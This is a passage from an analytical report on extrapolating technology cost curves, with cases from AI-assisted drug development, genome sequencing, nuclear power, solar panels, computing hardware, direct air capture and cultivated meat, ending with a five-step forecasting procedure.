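where d is the drug's effect in standard deviations. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs 392 patients per group, while a strong one with d = 0.8 needs 25. But a smaller trial isn't always a shorter one, because some diseases progress slowly and some side effects take years to appear.

Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Design took about 1% of that time, so an instant design would have saved almost no time. But testing took months instead of the usual years, because governments paid for work in advance, infections were common and the vaccine was about 94% effective.

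Slow trials also don't necessarily limit how many drugs are approved each year. If AI supplied ten times as many good candidates and trials still took six years, approvals could rise tenfold after six years. But hospitals would need enough patients, staff and money to run ten times as many trials. Delays would also add up wherever one discovery depended on the results of another.

Scannell doubts that AI will supply better candidates soon. About 1,500 cancer compounds were already in human trials in 2018, so the industry had plenty of molecules to test but lacked reliable ways to tell which ones would work. AI trained on data from unreliable tests will reproduce their errors. Companies also have little reason to pay for better tests, because once a trial proves that a biological mechanism works, competitors can use it for free. Scannell's essay is mostly about pattern recognition, but the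 systems Amodei describes might develop better tests. They would still have to check those tests against results in patients.

Trial results so far fit Scannell's view that AI helps most with chemistry. IQVIA (2026) found that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small and young drug companies succeeded in phase I, which mainly checks safety and dosage. Similar companies had a lower success rate without AI. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024) counted 21 successes in 24 phase I trials but only 4 in 10 phase II trials, which are the first real test of whether a drug works. That phase II result is close to the industry's usual rate, although ten trials are too few to rule out an improvement.

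Raising the success rate in phase I saves money only in that phase and the stages before it. The rate averaged 52% across the industry from 2011 to 2020, according to the Biotechnology Innovation Organization. Raising it to 75% would cut the number of drugs that must enter trials for each approval by 31%, but just as many would have to go through phases II and III, where companies spend much more per drug. Doubling the success rate in phase II would halve the number of drugs needed in that phase and every earlier stage.

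A few drugs have shown benefits as well as safety. In 2025 Insilico Medicine published a phase II trial of rentosertib, which it designed with AI to treat a fatal scarring of the lungs. After 12 weeks, the amount of air patients could breathe out had risen by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 who took 60 milligrams once a day, and fallen by 20 millilitres in the 17 on a placebo. In December 2025 Takeda reported success in two much larger phase III trials of zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that chemists found with the help of physics simulations and machine learning. Its target was already well known, so this success shows that computers can help design a good molecule, but gives little evidence about whether they can find new ways to treat disease.

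Drug development has not yet become faster overall. IQVIA reports that the time from start to finish has lengthened again and now matches the longest of the past decade. Most drugs that reached patients in 2025 entered development before modern AI was available, so these timelines can't show how AI will affect development times for drugs entering development now.

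## Limits of extending a cost curve to the future or to a new technology

Extrapolations of sequencing costs can fail badly. A straight line on a logarithmic scale from NHGRI's cost per genome in September 2001 to its cost in October 2007 gives a forecast of $1.3 million for October 2011. The actual cost was $7,743, because laboratories had switched to machines that read many fragments at once. A forecast that then extended the new, steeper trend would have been too low by a far larger factor. The forecasts in the table are this report's calculations from the costs in *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*.

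| Trend taken from | Forecast for | Forecast cost | Actual cost | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | October 2011 | $1.3 million | $7,743 | 170 times too high |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | May 2022 | a hundredth of a cent | $525 | 4.7 million times too low |
| September 2001 to October 2011 | May 2022 | 39 cents | $525 | 1,300 times too low |
| October 2011 to April 2015 | May 2022 | $1,200 | $525 | 2.3 times too high |

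Using the whole record up to 2011 improved the forecast, but it was still far off. A forecaster in 2011 who ignored the record and assumed that the cost would halve every two years would have predicted about $200, which is much closer.

An error range based on past fluctuations allows only for the kinds of change that have already happened. Costs had fallen fairly steadily until 2007, so for the forecast made that year, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a 95% range of only about $370,000 to $4.6 million for October 2011. The bottom of that range was almost fifty times the actual cost. By 2011 the record included the switch of machines, and the range calculated from it for May 2022 runs from far below a cent to about $20,000. That range included the actual cost but was too wide to plan with.

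### When costs rise with experience

Nuclear power is the best-documented case of a cost curve that slopes upwards. France built 58 pressurised-water reactors between the early 1970s and 2000, under central planning and stable regulation. Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, estimates that construction costs per kilowatt, in 1998 francs, rose from about 4,200 in 1974 to 7,000 in 1984 and 10,000 in 1990. The last four reactors cost about 14,500 francs per kilowatt, roughly 3.5 times as much as the early ones. A guideline for advanced reactors assumes costs fall by 6% with each doubling of capacity. At that rate, by this report's calculation, the last French reactors would have cost about 3,400 francs per kilowatt.

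Grubler mainly blames the design changes. The first reactors followed a proven American model. The state utility then ordered larger ones to save money, and the industry replaced American components with French ones. The programme ended with an entirely French design, and little of the earlier experience applied to it. Average construction time doubled from 63 months for the first six reactors to 126 months for the last four. If a builder spends money evenly and borrows it at 7%, that delay raises the total cost by about 21%, so the delay explains only a small part of the rise.

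The size of the French increase is uncertain because Grubler had no costs for individual reactors and inferred them from yearly spending. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2015), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, used figures the national audit office published in 2012 and found a smaller rise, with signs of learning among reactors of the same size and type. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, object that these figures leave out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs, as well as interest. They put the full cost of the programme at €106 billion instead of €73 billion. Both sides agree that the larger reactors were more expensive.

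American costs rose even faster. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) estimates a learning rate of −115% from 107 plants, meaning that costs more than doubled with each doubling of capacity. In three of the four most common standard designs, the first plant was cheaper than any later one. For one widely used design, 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 led to stricter rules and longer construction, but Koomey and colleagues point out that 40% of American cancellations came before it.

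Researchers disagree about whether nuclear costs must rise, mainly over the evidence from South Korea. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarises a study of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those built. The study found much milder cost increases outside the United States and a continuous decline in South Korea, where a single utility designs, builds and runs the plants. Koomey and colleagues reply that the Korean figures come from that utility, have not been independently audited and exclude interest. They add that, even in the study's own data, costs in almost every other country rose from the 1970s onwards.

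China provides a second exception. In *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) find that Chinese construction costs had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since. They credit stable regulation, cheap state finance and the gradual replacement of imported parts with domestic ones, some of which cost half as much. Chinese builders usually finish a reactor in five to six years. By contrast, recent construction in France cost more than $10 per watt, according to an official review they cite. The Chinese figures also lack independent verification, but the difference is large enough to suggest that institutions matter at least as much as the number of reactors built. A learning rate from one country therefore does not reliably predict costs in another.

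### Shortages of an input

Solar panels have had one of the steadiest long-run price declines of any energy technology, yet their price stayed close to $4 per watt from 2003 to 2008. Cumulative production more than quadrupled over that period, which at the long-run learning rate of 23% should have cut the price by at least 41%.

The cause was a shortage of purified silicon. Panel makers had relied largely on silicon left over from the chip industry, and their demand outgrew that supply. The price rose from about $25 per kilogram to more than $400 on the spot market in 2008. A panel then needed about 10 grams of silicon per watt, which cost 25 cents at the old price and $4 at the new one, as much as the finished panel sold for per watt. Long-term contracts at lower prices kept most manufacturers in business.

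Silicon is made from quartz, which is abundant, but there were too few refineries. Once companies had built more, the price of silicon collapsed, and by 2013 panels cost 82 cents per watt. Panel prices fell almost 80% in the five years after the five flat years, so a forecaster who had assumed the decline was over would have been wrong.

Computer memory ran into a similar shortage in late 2025, when chipmakers were shifting production towards the fast memory that AI chips use. Between September and November, Samsung raised its price for a common 32-gigabyte module from $149 to $239, which cancelled about a year of the long-run decline in memory prices. There was no reason for manufacturing costs to rise by 60% in two months, but a learning curve fitted to prices would show the shortage as negative learning.

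Rental prices for AI chips also fell less than expected from the improvement in new chips. Renting the eight H100 GPUs in Karpathy's training records cost $28 an hour in July 2024 and $24 in early 2026. If new chips improve at the rate Epoch AI estimates, an older chip should lose about a third of its rental value each year, which would have brought the price down to about $15. Two quoted prices are weak evidence, but the most likely explanation is that demand for computing grew so fast that owners could keep renting out old chips. Like the silicon shortage, this may end when supply catches up with demand.

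### Floors and gains that happen only once

Some cost declines end permanently. *Uncertainties in Technology Experience Curves for Energy-Economic Models* (Yeh and Rubin, 2011) describes a study of nine fighter aircraft whose learning curves began to flatten after about 125 planes. Extending the curve from the 100th plane to the 1,000th would have produced an error of about 25%. Boeing found the same flattening in a small aircraft and attributed it to the limits of a given set of tools.

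A cost floor is almost invisible in early data. Suppose a product costs $1,000, of which $50 can never fall, and the rest drops by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. After three doublings it costs $536, compared with $512 without the floor, and ordinary fluctuations would hide the difference. After fifteen doublings it costs $83 instead of $35. A forecaster therefore has to work out the floor from the product's materials and energy, because it shows up in prices too late to help.

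Physics sets a firm limit for some processes. Direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, has to separate a gas that makes up only about 0.042% of the air. The minimum energy per mole is approximately

W = R · T · ln(1 / x)

Here R is the gas constant, T the absolute temperature and x the share of carbon dioxide in the air. At room temperature this comes to about 120 kilowatt-hours per ton, or $6 at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Existing plants need roughly 2,000 kilowatt-hours, mostly as heat, which would cost $100 at the same price. Energy use could fall a lot before reaching the physical limit, but a plant with today's energy use could not reach a total cost of $100 per ton even if its equipment were free.

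Electricity sets a similar floor for the cost of computing. If an H100 and its cooling draw 1 kilowatt and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity accounts for 8 cents of a rental price of about $3 an hour. Even if chips of the same efficiency were free, computing would be at most 37 times cheaper, so any further fall has to come from chips that use less energy per operation.

The sequencing extrapolation fails a check of this kind. The letters read for one genome at 30x coverage take up at least 22 gigabytes. Storing them for one month at 2 cents per gigabyte costs about 45 cents, which is about 4,000 times the price the 2007–2011 trend predicts for sequencing the whole genome.

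Cost floors can also be set too high, as energy modellers did for solar power. A floor based on 10 grams of silicon per watt would also have been too high, because manufacturers have since cut the amount to about 2 grams. A defensible floor includes only the costs that no redesign can remove.

A trend can also slow because some of the past gains came from steps that can't be repeated indefinitely, such as storing numbers in fewer bits. Peak speed rose roughly 420-fold from NVIDIA's P100 to its B200, eight years later, and the table shows how much a forecast depends on which of the gains behind that rise recur. These figures are this report's own and measure speed, not speed per dollar.

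| Gains assumed to recur | Speed-up over the next eight years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 420-fold | 11 months |
| All except shorter numbers | 106-fold | 14 months |
| Only denser chips and more silicon | 14-fold | 2.1 years |

### Why new technologies are harder to forecast

A new technology has been through few doublings of cumulative production, and it often has no agreed unit of output. A carbon capture plant's cost per ton may be based on its nominal capacity, on the carbon dioxide it collects, or on what remains after subtracting the emissions from running it. Each choice gives a different starting cost and a different curve.

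Nobody knows how much experience the makers bring with them either. Yeh and Rubin describe a formula from the 1940s that adds this earlier experience, B, to the number of units made:

cost = a · (x + B)^−b

Suppose a company has made 100 units, and b is 0.32. If it had no earlier experience, the next 100 units will cut its cost per unit by 20%. If earlier work on similar products was worth 1,000 units, its experience grows only from 1,100 to 1,200 units, and the saving is 2.7%. A forecaster who ignores the earlier work will overestimate the saving, because most of that progress has already happened.

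The cost of a new technology often rises before it falls. In the 1970s American power companies began fitting coal plants with scrubbers that remove sulphur dioxide. Engineers had estimated costs from small trials and assumed that cheap materials would be good enough. The first full-sized scrubbers corroded, clogged and broke down, and the cost of a working system rose as much as fivefold. It began to fall only in the 1980s. Yeh and Rubin also report early increases for gas-fired power plants, wind power and solar power. After a fivefold rise, a technology with a learning rate of 20% needs more than seven doublings of cumulative production, an increase to about 150 times the starting level, to return to the original estimate.

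The power plants with carbon capture that Rubin later studied had no full-scale record, so he projected their costs from the learning rates of similar equipment. According to the National Academies' *Uses and Abuses of Learning, Experience, and Knowledge Curves*, the projected cost reductions after about 20 years varied by factors of 2 to 4, depending on the assumptions.

### Simple products and customised ones

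The type of product can help narrow the choice of learning rate. Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, reviewed the learning rates of low-carbon technologies and sorted the technologies by design complexity and need for customisation. Solar panels and LEDs, which are simple and nearly the same everywhere, became cheaper quickly. Costs fell slowly, if at all, for nuclear plants, biomass plants and carbon capture, which are complex, customised or both.

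IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation* (2020) explains why. Engineers can't easily simulate a very complex product or test it in a laboratory, so they have to build it and wait for results. Customisation makes knowledge go out of date, because what worked with one fuel, site or set of regulations may not work with the next. Climateer's *Which Technologies Have Learning Curves?* adds that a nuclear project can take ten years from first study to start-up, so testing a new idea can take as long. The blog notes that a complex product can still improve quickly if its parts are loosely connected, as in a smartphone. This agrees with McNerney and colleagues' model of interdependent parts.

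*Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonisation* (Wilson, 2023) finds that learning is faster for small, repeatable units than for large, indivisible ones. One gigawatt of capacity takes a single nuclear reactor or 2.5 million 400-watt solar panels, and manufacturers can try something new with each batch of panels.

However, researchers drew up these categories after the costs were known, and the categories explain differences between technologies better than differences between countries. For example, a reactor is just as complex in South Korea as in the United States, so complexity can't explain differences in cost between the two. The categories are most useful for ruling out optimistic comparisons, such as assuming that a new kind of power plant will have the learning rate of solar panels.

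### Projections compared with results

Direct air capture has had a price target of $100 per ton for years. According to Skytree's *Calculating Levelized Cost of CO₂*, the target comes from a 2018 study by the developer Carbon Engineering, which projected long-term costs of $94 to $232 per ton in 2016 dollars. Skytree, which also sells capture equipment, equates $100 in 2016 to about $130 in 2024, so the range would be roughly $122 to $302 in 2024 dollars.

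*Considering technology characteristics to project future costs of direct air capture* (Sievert, Schmidt and Steffen, 2024) uses a component-by-component method based on Malhotra and Schmidt's categories, as does Sievert's later geothermal study. It projects that direct air capture will cost $226 to $835 per ton of net removal at a scale of one billion tons. The plants contain compressors and other mature parts that manufacturers can't make much cheaper, as Renewable Carbon's *Cost of direct air carbon capture to remain higher than hoped* explains.

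Results so far are closer to the pessimistic end. When the Swiss company Climeworks opened its Mammoth plant in Iceland in 2024, it said its costs were closer to $1,000 per ton than to $100. The climate news site Latitude Media reports that Mammoth, designed to capture 36,000 tons a year, captured just over 100 tons in a year. If all of a plant's costs are fixed, a shortfall that large makes each ton more than 300 times as expensive as planned. But the plant was still incomplete, so the shortfall reflects a difficult start more than the technology's eventual cost. Climeworks has since more than doubled its capture performance and halved its operating cost per ton, according to ESG Today's *Climeworks Doubles CO2 Capture Performance at Iceland Carbon Removal Plant*.

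The table shows how much reaching the $100 target depends on the learning rate. It starts from a cost of $1,000 per ton and a capacity of 40,000 tons a year, the nominal capacity of Climeworks' two Icelandic plants.

| Learning rate | Doublings needed to reach $100 | Total capacity needed, tons a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.3 | 51 million |
| 15% | 14.2 | 740 million |
| 10% | 21.9 | 150 billion |

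At a learning rate of 10%, the industry would need a capacity of about four times the world's current carbon dioxide emissions. Halving the learning rate therefore makes an ambitious plan impossible, and too few plants have been built so far to tell which rate is right.

Projections for cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells in tanks, differ even more. In 2013 the Dutch scientist Mark Post presented a burger that had cost about €250,000. In 2021 the consultancy CE Delft projected a production cost of $5.66 per kilogram by 2030, while the engineer David Humbird calculated $37 to $51 per kilogram for large factories. Humbird assumed that the cells would grow more slowly and that sterile equipment and nutrients would cost more.

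Neither projection extends a learning curve, because there was no commercial production to fit one to. The price of the handmade burger is a useless starting point, since most of any fall from it comes from moving production out of the laboratory. Companies still sold only small quantities in the mid-2020s. A chicken product that went on sale in a Singapore shop in 2024 cost S$7.20 for 120 grams and contained 3% cultivated cells. A curve fitted to such prices would mainly track the cost of the plant protein in the other 97%.

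### A procedure for extrapolating

A forecaster can avoid most of these mistakes by following five steps, but the forecast will still be uncertain. The example is a forecast of the advertised price of reagents for a human genome in October 2031, and it uses this report's own numbers.

1. Fix the unit and the starting price. Here the unit is a genome at 30x coverage, and the lowest advertised price in October 2026 was $60. Like Lafond and colleagues, start from the latest price rather than from a fitted line.
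2. Choose a reference class, meaning a group of similar past cases, and include those that failed. For a new technology, this means products of similar complexity and need for customisation. For sequencing, the closest match is its own record since 2011, which contains both long slow periods and one sudden drop. NHGRI's costs fell by an average of 23% a year from 2011 to 2021, which would bring $60 down to $16.
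3. Attach an error range. Farmer and Lafond's formula gives an even chance of a price between $4 and $61, and a 95% range of about 33 cents to $790. Noise in the quarterly figures makes this range somewhat too wide, but the formula also can't foresee a new kind of machine.
4. Estimate the floor from the inputs that no redesign can remove, and discard any part of the range below it. The reagents' floor isn't public, but if it were $5, the bottom of the range would be impossible.
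5. Check what drives the fall. If the recent cuts came from fitting more reads onto each wafer, ask how much denser the wafer can get. If they came from competition, ask whether the competitors can keep selling at those prices. A plan to lower costs by buying more also needs evidence that production causes the fall.

At the workshop that the National Academies summarise, Nordhaus recommended repeating such forecasts with different assumptions, and even different models of learning, to see whether the policy conclusion still holds. Another participant, David Greene, thought forecasts for the next 10 to 15 years were much more reliable than later ones, and suggested adjusting policy as results came in. The sequencing record shows that even a four-year forecast can be unreliable.

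The width of the range should affect the decision as well as the forecast. Yeh and Rubin describe a model used to choose between energy technologies. When the learning rates were assumed to be certain, the best plan was to invest heavily and early in the future winner. When they were uncertain, the best plan was to spread the money over several technologies and expand each more slowly.
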